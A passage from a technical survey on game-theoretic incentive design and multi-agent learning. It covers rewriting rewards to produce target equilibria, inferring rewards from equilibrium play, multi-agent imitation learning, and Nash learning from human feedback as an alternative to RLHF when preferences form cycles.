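A mixed equilibrium has no such margin, because the players are exactly indifferent between the actions they mix. Raising the top-left payoff in the modified matching pennies from ⅓ to 0.4 would change Player 1's probability of showing heads from 0.75 to 0.73, and Player 2's from 0.5 to 0.49.

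An error in the payoffs matters more when the payoffs are small. If a designer used matching pennies with payoffs of ±0.01 to make a fair coin toss the unique equilibrium, adding 0.02 to the top-left payoff would move both players' probabilities of heads from ½ to ⅓. So keeping the payoffs as small as possible may also make the equilibrium most fragile. The value of the game is less sensitive, since it never changes by more than the largest error in any payoff.

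This also limits attackers who can only tamper with the data players use to estimate the rewards. The players could then estimate any of a range of games, and Wu and colleagues point out that these games generally won't all have the same mixed equilibrium. Their earlier work on such attacks therefore used only deterministic targets.

### Rewards from a short list

Sometimes a designer can only use certain rewards, such as win, lose and draw, or whole-dollar wages. *The Game Changer Problem* (Han, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studies this case for deterministic targets in one-shot games. In a two-player zero-sum game, three different values are necessary and sufficient. The target needs a middle value, with a lower value wherever Player 1 alone deviates and a higher value wherever Player 2 alone deviates.

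A designer can find the cheapest solution exactly when rewards must come from a finite list of values. If rewards can be any real number, there may be no cheapest solution, because a designer who needs one payoff to be greater than another can always lower the cost slightly by shrinking the gap. With a finite list, the smallest possible gap is one step. Han and colleagues' algorithm tries each permitted value for the target payoff and sets every other payoff to the closest permitted value that keeps the target a strict equilibrium.

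These results don't cover mixed targets, which may be impossible to produce. For example, no two-by-two zero-sum game with payoffs of −1, 0 and 1 has a unique equilibrium in which Player 1 plays one action with probability ¾ and the other with probability ¼. Player 2's choice would have to change the payoff three times as much under one of Player 1's actions as under the other, but with these payoffs the only possible nonzero changes are 1 and 2.

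### Making an action dominant

In a zero-sum game, a strict deterministic equilibrium is always the only equilibrium, but a general-sum game such as Chicken can have two strict equilibria. In general-sum games, a designer therefore can't establish that the target equilibrium is unique just by checking deviations from it.

Han and colleagues avoid this problem by making each player's target action strictly dominant, meaning it is the best choice whatever the others do. The target is then also the only correlated and coarse correlated equilibrium. Two reward values are enough for any number of players, with each player receiving the higher value for playing its target action and the lower value otherwise.

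A designer doesn't need to make the desired action dominant for every player. In the earlier game, each player gets 4 if both choose A and 3 if both choose B. To make A dominant for one player, the designer has to raise that player's payoff for choosing A alone from 0 to just over 3. The other player will then also choose A, so its rewards don't need to change. Making A dominant for both players would require twice as much added reward.

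The designer may be able to make this change for free by promising payments instead of rewriting the rewards. Dov Monderer and Moshe Tennenholtz introduced this idea in 2003 as k-implementation, where k is the amount the designer ends up paying. In the same game, suppose the designer promises 4 to any player who chooses A when the other chooses B. Both players then choose A, so the designer pays nothing. This works only if the players believe the designer would pay.

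The designer must give out extra rewards if the target isn't already an equilibrium. In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent gains 2 by defecting against a cooperator. To get both agents to cooperate, the designer must give each slightly more than 2 every time, for a total of just over 4.

A designer can't produce a mixed equilibrium by making actions strictly dominant, because an agent with a strictly dominant action has no reason to play any other. But in a general-sum game with two players and two actions each, a designer can sometimes change one player's mixture by adjusting only the other's rewards, as in the inspection game. In matching pennies, suppose the designer reduces Player 2's payoffs to ±⅓ when Player 1 shows heads, and leaves Player 1's rewards unchanged. Player 1 must then show heads with probability ¾ to keep Player 2 indifferent. Wu and colleagues leave extending their method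 to general-sum games for future work.

The players may also be able to create a new equilibrium without an outside designer. In *Maximizing Social Welfare with Side Payments* (2025), players commit to paying one another in a series of steps, until a chosen deterministic profile becomes an equilibrium. But the original mixed equilibrium also remains, so the players still have to settle on one of the two.

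### Designing incentives by simulation

In a large system, a designer may have a goal but no particular policy profile in mind. Mguni, Sison and colleagues (2019), in *Coordinating the Crowd*, give the example of a taxi firm that wants its freelance drivers to spread out to match demand. Their method simulates the drivers as reinforcement learners, adds a bonus or penalty to their rewards, and lets them learn an equilibrium. The designer then scores the outcome, and a search method called Bayesian optimisation uses the results so far to choose the next bonus or penalty to try. Mguni and colleagues applied the method to a logistics problem with 2,000 agents and to tolls in part of London's road network.

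The method assumes that the game is a Markov potential game. It also requires a good model of the agents' original rewards, and simulated learners that reach the same equilibrium as the real agents would. Mguni and colleagues argue that the game remains a potential game after the designer adds the bonus. This is true if every agent gets the same bonus at each step, because the bonus then adds to the potential, but it can fail if the agents get different amounts. For example, if two agents have no rewards of their own and the designer rewards them according to the rules of rock-paper-scissors, the game has no potential.

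### Payments that depend on history

Rewards can also depend on what happened earlier in the game. *Synthesis of Reward Machines for Multi-Agent Equilibrium Design* (Najib and Perelli, 2024) uses a reward machine, a program with finite memory that follows the game and sets each agent's reward. Together, the original game and the machine form a larger game whose states also include the machine's memory.

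In one example, a robot carries goods from a loading bay to a store through a left or right corridor, then returns directly to the bay. Suppose it can also turn back in either corridor. The designer gets a reward of 2 each time the robot reaches the store and 1 each time it uses the left corridor, since the right one is under maintenance. The robot has no preferences of its own. At each step, the designer can give the robot a reward of 1 or nothing, and any reward it gives is subtracted from its own.

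If the designer gives a reward of 1 at the store, the robot makes deliveries but may use either corridor. If it uses the right-hand corridor, the designer's average reward is ⅓ per step. If the designer rewards the robot for using the left corridor instead, the robot goes back and forth between the bay and that corridor, and the designer gets no reward. Rewarding the robot in both places makes it deliver by the left corridor, but the designer's average is still ⅓. A reward machine can withhold the store reward unless the robot came through the left corridor, which raises the designer's average to ⅔.

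A payment scheme may create more than one equilibrium. Najib and Perelli therefore ask separately whether payments within a budget can improve the designer's best equilibrium and whether they can improve the worst. Improving the worst is the safer goal for a designer who can't choose which equilibrium the agents play. Both questions are NP-hard or coNP-hard, so they are hard to answer in large games. The agents in this model use deterministic policies with finite memory, so the method doesn't address target equilibria in which agents randomize.

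### Steering agents that are still learning

So far, the designer has relied on the players to find the equilibrium. In 2023, Brian Zhang and colleagues studied a related problem called steering, in which a designer pays no-regret learners while they are still learning. For example, in the game with actions A and B, promising 4 to a player who chooses A alone makes A always better than B by at least 1. A player's average regret per round for not always choosing A is therefore at least the share of rounds in which it chose B. If that regret falls to 0.05, the player has chosen B at most 5% of the time.

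The designer pays one player only when the other chooses B, so the average payment to each player is then at most 0.2 per round. This average approaches zero as the players' average regret does, but the total paid can keep growing. If average regret after T rounds is 1/√T, for example, the designer may have paid each player up to 400 after 10,000 rounds and 4,000 after a million. Once the payments stop, the no-regret guarantee doesn't ensure that the players stay at A, because they would also have no regret if both always chose B.

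Mixed target profiles are harder to reach this way. If a designer makes a mixed profile the only equilibrium of a zero-sum game, no-regret learners match it only in how often they play each action over the long run, so an opponent who could predict their current policies could still exploit them.

The cost may also differ from what the designer expects. Wu and colleagues calculate the long-run cost per round as if the players chose their actions independently, but no-regret learning doesn't guarantee independence. In rock-paper-scissors, two players who always matched each other, choosing each action a third of the time, would have no regret. A designer who changed only the payoffs for ties would then pay in every round instead of one round in three.

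## Can rewards be inferred from equilibrium play?

Even an observer who knows every agent's policy exactly can usually infer only part of the agents' rewards from equilibrium play. Many reward functions can produce the same play, and they may lead to different behaviour once the game changes. This matters to a designer who wants, for example, to predict how agents will respond to a new fine or to train programs with the same goals in a new environment.

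Inverse reinforcement learning is the task of finding a reward function that explains observed behaviour. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced it for a single agent in 2000. Even with one agent, the answer isn't unique. A reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, so it fits any behaviour. Doubling a reward or adding potential-based shaping doesn't change which policies are optimal.

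With several agents, the observer must also assume a solution concept, such as Nash equilibrium, and account for the possibility that the agents have reached one of several equilibria. The observer also learns less about each agent's reward, because the reward depends on the joint action but the agent's choices depend only on its average over the others' possible actions.

### Motives in the inspection game

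In the earlier inspection game, the agent cheats 20% of the time and the overseer checks 25% of the time, and at these rates each is indifferent between its two actions. An observer who sees only the rates, and treats each side as a lone optimiser that sometimes makes mistakes, will wrongly conclude that the agent prefers to comply and the overseer prefers not to check. If the cost of checking halved, cheating would fall to 10%, and the observer would think the agent had become more honest, although only the overseer's payoffs had changed.

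An observer who knows that this is a Nash equilibrium can learn about each side's rewards from the other's behaviour. The agent cheats 20% of the time, the rate that makes the overseer indifferent between checking and not checking, so 20% equals c/d, the cost of a check divided by the loss from unchecked cheating. The overseer checks 25% of the time, which equals g/f, the agent's gain from cheating divided by the fine.

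These are only ratios, so a gain of 1 with a fine of 4 fits the observations as well as a gain of 10 with a fine of 40. From the ratio alone, the overseer can work out that committing to check slightly more than 25% of the time would deter cheating. But it can't predict the effect of paying the agent 0.5 for complying, which would lower the equilibrium checking rate to 12.5% in the first case and to 23.75% in the second.

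The conclusions also depend on which solution concept the observer assumes. In an entropy-regularised equilibrium with τ = 1, each side's behaviour depends partly on its own payoffs. Under this assumption, if the gain from cheating is 1, the observer estimates the fine at about 9.5 instead of 4. If a check costs 1, the observer concludes that the overseer gains about 0.5 from each act of cheating it misses, instead of losing 5. Both models fit the observed rates perfectly, so the observer can't tell from the rates which is right.

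### Rewards that fit one equilibrium

An observer can look for the feasible reward set, which contains every reward function that makes the observed policies an equilibrium, rather than pick a single reward function. Freihaut and Ramponi (2025), in *On Feasible Rewards in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show how large this set can be. In their example, two hunters each choose to hunt a stag or a hare, and the observer sees both choose stag. This shows only that neither would gain by switching to hare alone. The game has eight payoffs, four for each hunter. The observation gives two inequalities that involve four of these payoffs and leaves the other four unrestricted.

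Freihaut and Ramponi give two games that fit. In the first, the hunters get 2 each if both hunt stag, −1 each if both hunt hare, and 0 each otherwise. Hunting stag is better whatever the other hunter does, so both hunting hare is not an equilibrium, although it was in the original game. In the second, the hunters get 2 each if both hunt stag and −10 each if both hunt hare. If they choose differently, the one hunting hare gets 2 and the other gets −1. This game has extra equilibria in which the hunters make different choices, as in Chicken.

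The problem grows with the number of agents. In a one-shot game with ten agents and two actions each, every agent has 1,024 payoffs. A deterministic equilibrium gives only one inequality per agent, which compares two of that agent's payoffs.

Freihaut and Ramponi consider keeping only the rewards that preserve every equilibrium of the original game. This would rule out both examples above. But the observer has seen only one equilibrium, and finding even one in a general-sum Markov game can take too long to be practical.

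A mixed equilibrium is more informative, because the indifference condition gives equations instead of inequalities. However, this makes the feasible set very sensitive to rare actions. *Optimal Rates for Feasible Payoff Set Estimation in Games* (Barbara, Poiani and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a player has two actions and the data contain only one. The other action may be much worse if the player never uses it, but it must be exactly as good if the player uses it once in a million rounds. An observer with a thousand rounds of data can't tell these cases apart.

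An observer needs about 3/π rounds to be 95% confident of seeing an action of probability π at least once. Barbara and colleagues prove that no method can reliably estimate the feasible set from exact equilibrium play unless every action the players use has a known minimum probability. If the observer instead assumes only that no player can gain more than α by switching strategy, they can estimate the feasible set, but a small α may require much more data.

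### What noisy play reveals

If the agents play an entropy-regularised equilibrium, also known as a quantal response equilibrium, they use every action with positive probability. The formula for their policies then gives an equation for any two actions a and a′ of agent i in a one-shot game:

τ ln[ πᵢ(a) / πᵢ(a′) ] = uᵢ(a) − uᵢ(a′)

where uᵢ(a) is agent i's average payoff from a, given the others' policies. An observer who knows τ can therefore work out how much better one action is than another.

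Equilibrium play still leaves many payoffs undetermined. In a two-player zero-sum game with m actions for one player and n for the other, it gives m + n − 2 independent equations for mn unknown payoffs. A two-by-two game has two equations for four unknowns, and a ten-by-ten game has 18 equations for 100. A general-sum game has the same number of equations and twice as many unknowns.

Freihaut and Ramponi show that the equations determine only an agent's average rewards over the other agent's actions. When the overseer checks 25% of the time, an agent that gets 1 from unchecked cheating and −3 from checked cheating averages 0. Payoffs of 2 and −6, or 0 and 0, give the same average. If the overseer started checking 35% of the time, the averages would be −0.4, −0.8 and 0, so an observer who knew only the original average couldn't predict how the agent would respond. In a Markov game, even the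 average rewards are ambiguous, because shaping can change them without changing anyone's policy.

Knowing more about the game's structure helps. In another version of the stag hunt from Freihaut and Ramponi, the hunters get 3 each if both hunt stag, 1 each if both hunt hare, and 0 otherwise. With τ = 2 for the first hunter and τ = 1 for the second, they hunt stag 78% and 89% of the time. An observer who knows both values of τ and that the payoffs are symmetric can combine the two equations to find that stag is worth 3 more than hare if the other hunter hunts stag, and 1 less if the other hunts hare. This rules out both of the misleading games above, although the four payoffs themselves remain unknown. If the hunters had the same τ and hunted stag equally often, the two equations would be identical and the observer couldn't determine either difference.

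Another approach is to assume that the reward is the sum of one part that depends on the first player's action and another that depends on the second player's. In a one-shot zero-sum game, the observer can then recover each part up to a constant. But under this assumption, neither player's best action depends on what the other does. The assumption therefore doesn't hold in the inspection game, where cheating is the better choice only if the overseer doesn't check.

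Freihaut and Ramponi use entropy regularisation partly to ensure a unique equilibrium. But a general-sum game can still have several equilibria if τ is small, as the earlier game with two drivers shows. The equations hold at every equilibrium, so the observer can still use them to learn about the rewards, but may not be able to predict which equilibrium the agents will play in a new game.

### Estimating rewards in zero-sum games

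In *Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games*, Liao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) assume that each payoff is a weighted sum of d known features, so the observer has to find d weights instead of mn payoffs. For example, a delivery firm's payoff might depend only on distance and price. The equations are linear in the weights, and they have a unique solution exactly when d of them are independent. This is called the rank condition, and it can't hold if d is greater than m + n − 2.

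If the rank condition fails, many sets of weights fit the data, so Liao and colleagues construct a confidence set. They estimate the players' policies from how often each action occurs, then keep all weights, up to a size limit, that satisfy the resulting equations to within a threshold. The threshold shrinks as the number of observations N grows. The distance between the confidence set and the true feasible set shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, so reducing it tenfold takes about a hundred times as much data.

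They tested the method on simulated players with τ = 2, using between a thousand and a million observations. In one game, one player had four actions and the other had six, which gave eight equations for two weights, and the estimated weights approached the true ones at the expected rate. In another, each player had six actions, which gave ten equations for six weights, but too few of the equations were independent, so the rank condition failed. The estimated weights didn't converge to the true ones, but the equilibrium calculated from them approached the true equilibrium.

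Liao and colleagues also simulated a Markov game with four states, five actions per player and six steps. The table gives the average errors over 100 runs. Equilibrium error measures how far the predicted action probabilities are from the true ones.

| Observations | Reward error | Equilibrium error |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 2.46 | 0.0071 |
| 20,000 | 1.90 | 0.0051 |
| 50,000 | 1.56 | 0.0033 |
| 100,000 | 1.44 | 0.0024 |

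With ten times as much data, the equilibrium error fell by 66% but the reward error fell by only 41%. An accurate prediction of play in the original game is therefore weak evidence that the estimated rewards are right. These tests don't show how well the method would work on real players, because the simulated players followed the assumed model exactly and the method was given the correct τ.

An observer rarely knows τ. Virk, Amaglobeli and Syed (2025), in *Blind Inverse Game Theory*, point out that doubling both τ and all the rewards leaves the equilibrium unchanged, so a careful player with little at stake behaves like a careless player with a lot at stake. The paper removes this ambiguity by fixing the overall size of the weights in advance. The weights and τ are then unique exactly when the rank condition holds and at least one player doesn't choose all its actions equally often. Matching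 pennies fails the second requirement because both players choose each action half the time, whatever the stakes and τ are.

If the observer assumes the wrong size, the estimated weights and τ are all off by the same factor, so the weights keep the right proportions. In a simulation by Virk and colleagues, the error in the proportions stayed low for assumed sizes from a tenth to ten times the true size. The proportions show which features matter most to the players, but not how large a bonus would change their behaviour.

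### Learning by changing one's own policy

An overseer that takes part in the game can learn more by varying its own policy. Suppose it commits to checking 25% of the time, and an agent with τ = 1 responds by cheating half the time. The overseer can infer that g = f/4, but more rounds at the same checking rate will only confirm this. If it then checks 35% of the time and cheating falls to 40%, it gets a second equation, g − 0.35f = −0.4. Together, the equations give a gain of 1 and a fine of 4.

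Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi (2026), in *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games*, study this approach in one-shot games that are played repeatedly. A leader commits to a policy, and a follower responds with some randomness. They prove that in some games, a leader that only observes responses to a single fixed policy cannot be confident of finding a nearly optimal policy, however much data it collects.

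One algorithm for learning a follower's rewards starts by having the leader try a planned range of policies. After each later response, it finds the follower's most likely reward weights and chooses the policy that should best reduce the remaining uncertainty. The leader's loss from relying on estimated rewards falls roughly in proportion to 1/√K, where K is the number of rounds, and no algorithm can achieve a faster rate in every game. However, the guarantee may require a very long initial phase if the follower's rewards are large relative to its randomness, because such a follower rarely takes anything but its preferred action.

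Bergerault and colleagues tested the algorithm on a simulated game between rangers and a poacher. It did about as well as the alternatives or better, even though some of them had the advantage of data from equilibrium play. But their model assumes the follower responds to each policy without thinking ahead. A poacher who knew the rangers were learning might avoid a favourite area at first so they would leave it unguarded later.

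### Imitation without rewards

A designer who only wants to reproduce good behaviour could train a program to copy demonstrations, without using rewards. Tang, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Agent Imitation Learning*, consider a mediator that learns to recommend actions to a group of agents by copying an expert mediator. For example, a new navigation app might learn from the recommendations of an older version.

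They compare two measures of success. Let Jᵢ(σ) be agent i's expected return if everyone follows mediator σ, and let σ_E be the expert. The value gap is the most that any agent loses when the copy replaces the expert and everyone obeys:

maxᵢ [ Jᵢ(σ_E) − Jᵢ(σ) ]

The second measure, the regret gap, accounts for agents that may not follow the mediator's recommendations. A mediator's regret is the most any agent could gain by deviating from its recommendations while the others follow theirs. The regret gap is the copy's regret minus the expert's. With a single agent that can deviate in any way, the two measures are equal, because the best deviation from either mediator is to play optimally.

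With several agents, a copy of the expert can have no value gap but a large regret gap. Suppose a driver earns 0.5 per step on the main road. It could instead enter a private lane, which it can't leave, and earn 1 per step if a gatekeeper opened the gate or nothing if the gate stayed shut. The gatekeeper earns the same either way. The expert sends the driver along the main road and would tell the gatekeeper to keep the gate shut if the driver entered the lane. The driver never enters, so the demonstrations don't include that instruction. A copy that would tell the gatekeeper to open the gate matches every demonstration, but under that copy the driver could gain 50 over 100 steps by entering the lane.

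Tang and colleagues prove that this can happen even if the copy visits every state and takes every joint action exactly as often as the expert. The regret gap can still grow in proportion to the number of steps H. More demonstrations of the same kind don't help, because they don't show what the expert would recommend in states that agents reach only by disobeying. Closing the regret gap does preserve equilibria. For example, if no agent can gain more than 0.1 by disobeying the expert, and the regret gap is at most 0.2, then no agent can gain more than 0.3 by disobeying the copy.

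The two algorithms, MALICE and BLADES, get the missing information in different ways. MALICE assumes the expert visits every state with probability at least β, and gives more weight to demonstrations in states that would become common if some agent deviated. BLADES needs no such coverage, but it simulates deviations and queries the expert for recommendations in the states they reach. This is practical if the expert is an older program that still runs, but much harder if the demonstrations are recordings of people.

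Both algorithms also need mistakes to be recoverable, meaning no single action can change an agent's expected return by more than some amount u. The guarantee is weak if one deviation can cause a crash that affects the rest of the run. If training reduces the copying error to ε, both algorithms have a regret gap of at most a constant times εuH. For ordinary copying, the bound is εuH/β, which is a hundred times as large if β is 0.01. MALICE avoids the factor of 1/β by measuring its error on the states that deviations reach, but it still has to learn what to do in rare states from the few demonstrations that include them.

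Tang and colleagues didn't test either algorithm and leave practical versions to future work. As written, both algorithms enumerate every deviation they guard against. An agent with ten states and two actions has about a million deterministic ways to respond to its recommendations, so a practical version would have to search for the most profitable deviations instead of listing every possible one.

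## What changes when AI models are trained on preferences that form cycles?

Developers often train language models by asking people which of two replies they prefer and inferring a reward from their choices. If most people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no reward can reproduce these preferences. Developers can instead treat the choice of reply as a two-player zero-sum game and train the model to play its equilibrium. The model may then have to choose at random among different replies to the same question.

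### Fitting a reward to comparisons

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the language model is a policy π that gives a probability for each possible reply y to a prompt. Raters compare pairs of replies, and the developer fits a reward r(y) with the Bradley–Terry model:

P(y ≻ y′) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(y′) − r(y)))

Here P(y ≻ y′) is the probability that a randomly chosen rater prefers y to y′. Two replies with equal rewards each win half the time. A reply wins 73% of the time if its reward is 1 higher, and 90% if it is 2.2 higher. The developer chooses the rewards that make the raters' actual choices most likely. In practice, the developer trains a neural network to predict these rewards, so that the network can also score replies no rater has seen.

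The developer then trains the language model π to maximise the expected reward minus a penalty, τ KL(π, μ), for differing from a reference model μ, usually the model before this stage. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two models give every reply the same probability and grows as their probabilities differ more. The best policy is π(y) ∝ μ(y) exp(r(y)/τ), so a small τ puts nearly all the probability on the reply with the highest reward.

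### Three replies in a cycle

Suppose a prompt has three possible replies, A, B and C. Raters prefer A to B 90% of the time, B to C 60% of the time and C to A 70% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the first rate implies that A's reward is 2.20 higher than B's, and the second implies that B's is 0.41 higher than C's. Raters should then prefer A to C 93% of the time, but they do so only 30% of the time.

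If raters compare all three pairs equally often, the best fit gives A a reward of 0.14, C a reward of 0 and B a reward of −0.55.

| Comparison | Raters | Fitted model |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 90% | 67% |
| B over C | 60% | 37% |
| C over A | 70% | 47% |

The fitted model picks the wrong winner in two of the three comparisons, and it ranks A first even though A loses to C 70% of the time. Without a penalty, the trained model would always answer A. With τ = 0.1 and a reference model that gives each reply the same probability, it would answer A 80% of the time and C almost all of the remaining time.

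A comes first because it has the highest average win rate, at 60%, against 55% for C and 35% for B. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, set out a proof that the fitted rewards always rank replies by average win rate. At the best fit, each reply's predicted average win rate equals its actual one, and in the model a higher reward always means a higher average win rate. Ranking options by average win rate is a voting method called the Borda rule.

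The average depends on which replies the raters see. Suppose the comparisons include a reworded copy of C that raters treat exactly like C. A's average win rate falls to 50% and C's is 53%, so C now ranks first. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024) prove in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* that whenever the Bradley–Terry model doesn't fit the preferences exactly, the fitted reward depends on how often each reply appears in the data. A developer who keeps retraining on replies from the latest model could therefore cycle from A to C to B and back to A. When the model mostly answers A, C has the highest average win rate. When it mostly answers C, B does, and when it mostly answers B, A does.

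According to Halpern and colleagues, many developers record only the majority's choice for each pair. In this example, each reply would then win one comparison and lose one, so all three would get the same reward.

### The preference game

Munos and colleagues propose an alternative called Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF). They train a preference model that takes two replies and predicts P(y ≻ y′) directly, without assuming that each reply has a score of its own. Two policies then play a game in which each draws a reply to the same prompt, and each policy's payoff is the probability that a rater prefers its reply. The payoffs always add up to 1, so the minimax theorem applies as it does in a zero-sum game. The equilibrium policy has the highest worst-case win rate:

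π* = arg max_π min_π′ P(π ≻ π′)

In the example, this policy gives replies A, B and C with probabilities 1/7, 2/7 and 4/7. A wins against it (0.5 × 1 + 0.9 × 2 + 0.3 × 4)/7 = 50% of the time, counting a tie as half a win, and so do B and C, so no other policy can beat it more than half the time. Each reply's probability is proportional to the winning margin between the other two, so C is the most likely reply because A beats B by the largest margin. If one reply beat both of the others, the equilibrium policy would always choose it.

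Munos and colleagues argue that the equilibrium also changes more smoothly when the mix of raters changes. Their example has three types of rater, each of which cares about only one of the three comparisons. If the first type's share falls from 34% to 32%, with the other two types always equally common, a policy that maximises the fitted reward switches from always giving one reply to always giving another. The equilibrium probabilities change by at most two percentage points. But equilibrium probabilities can also jump. In the example with A, B and C, the equilibrium probability of A is about 20% if C beats A just over half the time, and 100% if C beats A just under half the time.

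As in RLHF, the developer can penalise each policy for departing from the reference model:

P_τ(π ≻ π′) = P(π ≻ π′) − τ KL(π, μ) + τ KL(π′, μ)

Munos and colleagues prove that this game has exactly one equilibrium for any τ above zero. If the reference model gives every reply the same probability, the penalty is equivalent to the entropy bonus described earlier. In that case, the example's equilibrium probabilities are 28%, 20% and 52% when τ is 0.1, and 15%, 27% and 58% when τ is 0.01.

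RLHF and NLHF can disagree even when preferences have no cycle and fit the Bradley–Terry model perfectly. In another example from Munos and colleagues, three replies have rewards of 0, 0.69 and 2.20, and the policy must give the worst reply exactly twice as often as the best. Mixing the worst and best replies gives an average reward of 0.73, higher than the 0.69 from always giving the middle reply. But raters prefer the middle reply to the mixture 50.5% of the time. A strong penalty for departing from the reference model can have a similar effect to this restriction.

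### How Nash-MD finds the equilibrium

As in matching pennies, simple learning rules may approach the equilibrium only on average, and a developer who wanted to use the average policy would have to store many past versions of a large model. Munos and colleagues designed an algorithm, Nash-MD, whose current policy converges. Each round has two steps:

πₜᵘ(y) ∝ πₜ(y)^(1−ητ) μ(y)^(ητ)

πₜ₊₁(y) ∝ πₜᵘ(y) exp(η P(y ≻ πₜᵘ))

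The first step blends the current policy with the reference model. The second raises the probability of replies that do well against the blend, and η controls the size of this step. If A, B and C start out equally likely, their win rates against the blend are 57%, 40% and 53%, so the first round favours A, as does the fitted reward. As A becomes more common, C's win rate rises and the policy shifts towards C.

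After T rounds, the KL divergence between the equilibrium and the current policy is at most 8/(τ²(T + 1)). With τ = 0.1, this bound takes about 80,000 rounds to fall to 0.01. The proof assumes that the algorithm can adjust each reply's probability separately, which isn't true of a neural network.

Munos and colleagues tested a neural-network version on summarising Reddit posts, with Google's PaLM 2 language model as the judge. Their main setting, β, controls how much of the reference model is mixed into the opponent. At β = 0 the model plays against itself, and at β = 1 it plays against the fixed reference. The version with β = 0.125 did best and beat a model trained with RLHF 59.8% of the time. The β = 0 version won 48.9% of the time against the same model, and the β = 1 version won 14.8%. They say these tests don't show that NLHF is better than RLHF, because the two methods relied on different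 learned models and a fair comparison would need larger experiments.

### Maximal lotteries and dueling bandits

Germain Kreweras proposed the equilibrium of the preference game in the 1960s as a way to combine votes, and Peter Fishburn developed the theory in 1984. Voting theorists call this equilibrium a maximal lottery, a probability distribution over options that, on average, does not lose a majority comparison to any other distribution. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) notes that a linear program can compute it.

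The same idea appeared in research on dueling bandits, in which a learner repeatedly picks two options and sees only which one wins. In *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues (2025) credit Miroslav Dudík and colleagues with treating this problem as a symmetric two-player game in 2015. Researchers in that field call the equilibrium a von Neumann winner.

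*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) compared RLHF with an equilibrium method by training a small language model, Gemma 2 2B, to name its favourite colour. The training data were 2,048 comparisons from simulated raters. In one test, two-fifths of the raters ranked red first, then green, then blue, and the rest ranked blue first, then red, then green. The model trained with RLHF almost always answered red, while the one trained with the equilibrium method almost always answered blue. When the researchers removed green from the options, RLHF switched to blue, although every rater still ranked red and blue in the same order as before.

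In another test, the raters' preferences formed a symmetrical cycle. The equilibrium method gave each colour about a third of the time, while RLHF settled on green, which was no more popular than the others. The test shows that training can produce the intended mixture when replies are single words. This may be harder when replies run to several paragraphs, because the model has to spread the mixture over a long series of word choices.

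Maura-Rivero and colleagues treat the choice of red as a failure, because 60% of raters put blue first. But red was everyone's first or second choice, while 40% put blue last. Halpern and colleagues explain that the Borda rule favours broadly acceptable options over those with strong support from a narrower majority. Some people would consider that an advantage, though critics say it rewards bland replies.

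### Newer training methods

Tiapkin and colleagues studied the simplest form of self-play, in which a model repeatedly improves its win rate against its current self. They proved that it converges if the penalty for leaving the reference model is strong enough, but found that it may be unstable when the penalty is weaker. To fix this, they use the proximal-point method, which adds a second penalty for moving away from the previous policy and solves the resulting game at each step. In effect, each player responds to the other's new policy instead of the other's old one. In the earlier matching-pennies example, each step would then divide the squared distance from equilibrium by 1 + η² instead of multiplying it by that factor.

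The practical version, Nash Prox, uses a slowly updated copy of the model as the second reference. Tiapkin and colleagues trained Gemma 3 4B with it and used a larger Gemma model as the judge. Nash Prox won 56.3% of comparisons against Online IPO, which is equivalent to simple self-play. It won 53.4% against Online DPO, which trains directly on comparisons but still assumes the Bradley–Terry model. The margin of error was 1.7 points. Online DPO beat Online IPO 52.8% of the time, so aiming for an equilibrium did not by itself give better results. They left Nash-MD out of this test because they estimated that each configuration would take about a thousand hours of processor time.

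In *Multiplayer Nash Preference Optimization*, Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025) extend the game to more than two players, so that each policy competes against a population of opponents. They report better results than two-player methods on instruction-following tests. However, the minimax theorem doesn't cover games with more than two players.

Hu, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Towards General Preference Alignment*, apply the idea to diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise. Their method, Diff.-NPO, generates eight images for each prompt and learns from the best and the worst. They measured how often the trained model's images scored higher than the original model's, averaged over five automatic scorers. On one set of prompts, this win rate for Stable Diffusion 1.5 was 78.5% with Diff.-NPO and 74.8% with Online DPO. On another set, the win rates for SDXL, a larger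 model, were 77.0% and 72.0%.

These results provide little evidence about cycles. Hu and colleagues used the same five scorers to choose the training images and to judge the results, with no human raters. They chose the best and worst images by averaging the scorers' rankings, which is the Borda rule again. An average ranking can't contain a cycle, so the eight images for a prompt never formed one. The improvement must have come from some other feature of the training, such as Diff.-NPO keeping the model close to both its previous version and the original. Weighting the two equally produced the best overall results.

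### How common are cycles?

Cycles can arise even if every rater is consistent. In an example from Munos and colleagues, one rater ranks the replies A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. If three raters each ranked three replies in a random order, a cycle like this would occur one time in 18. With many such raters, the chance would be about 9%. Real raters' opinions aren't random, so the true rate could be higher or lower.

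*Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (2026) cites research going back to 1954 and describes pooled human judgments and the verdicts of language-model judges as "routinely intransitive", meaning that they often contain cycles. But the experiments above don't show how often cycles affect the training of language models. Maura-Rivero and colleagues built a cycle into their data, and Tiapkin and colleagues don't report separate win rates for prompts with and without cycles.

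The summarisation test by Munos and colleagues gives a little evidence about differences between whole models. The version with β = 0.125 beat every other model in the test, so the best choice was clear. Three of the others formed a cycle: the RLHF model beat self-play, self-play beat the version with β = 0.5, and that version beat the RLHF model. But two of these wins were by 50.1% to 49.9%, so the cycle could easily be due to chance.

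If cycles come from pooling people who disagree, a developer could avoid pooling them. In the example with three consistent raters, a model that received the rater's identity could give each rater their favourite reply without randomising. Halpern and colleagues describe methods that learn a separate reward for each group of raters or adapt one to each user. They warn that too much personalisation may reinforce what users already believe. A model that doesn't receive the user's identity still needs a single policy for everyone.

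### Is an imaginary opponent the right standard?

The usual defence of training a language model against an opponent, even though its users aren't usually judging a contest, is that the equilibrium policy guarantees a win rate of at least 50% against any alternative, including models that don't exist yet. Like minimax-Q, though, this policy doesn't exploit weak opponents. If an existing model always answers B, a model that always answers A will beat it 90% of the time, while the equilibrium policy will beat it only 50% of the time.

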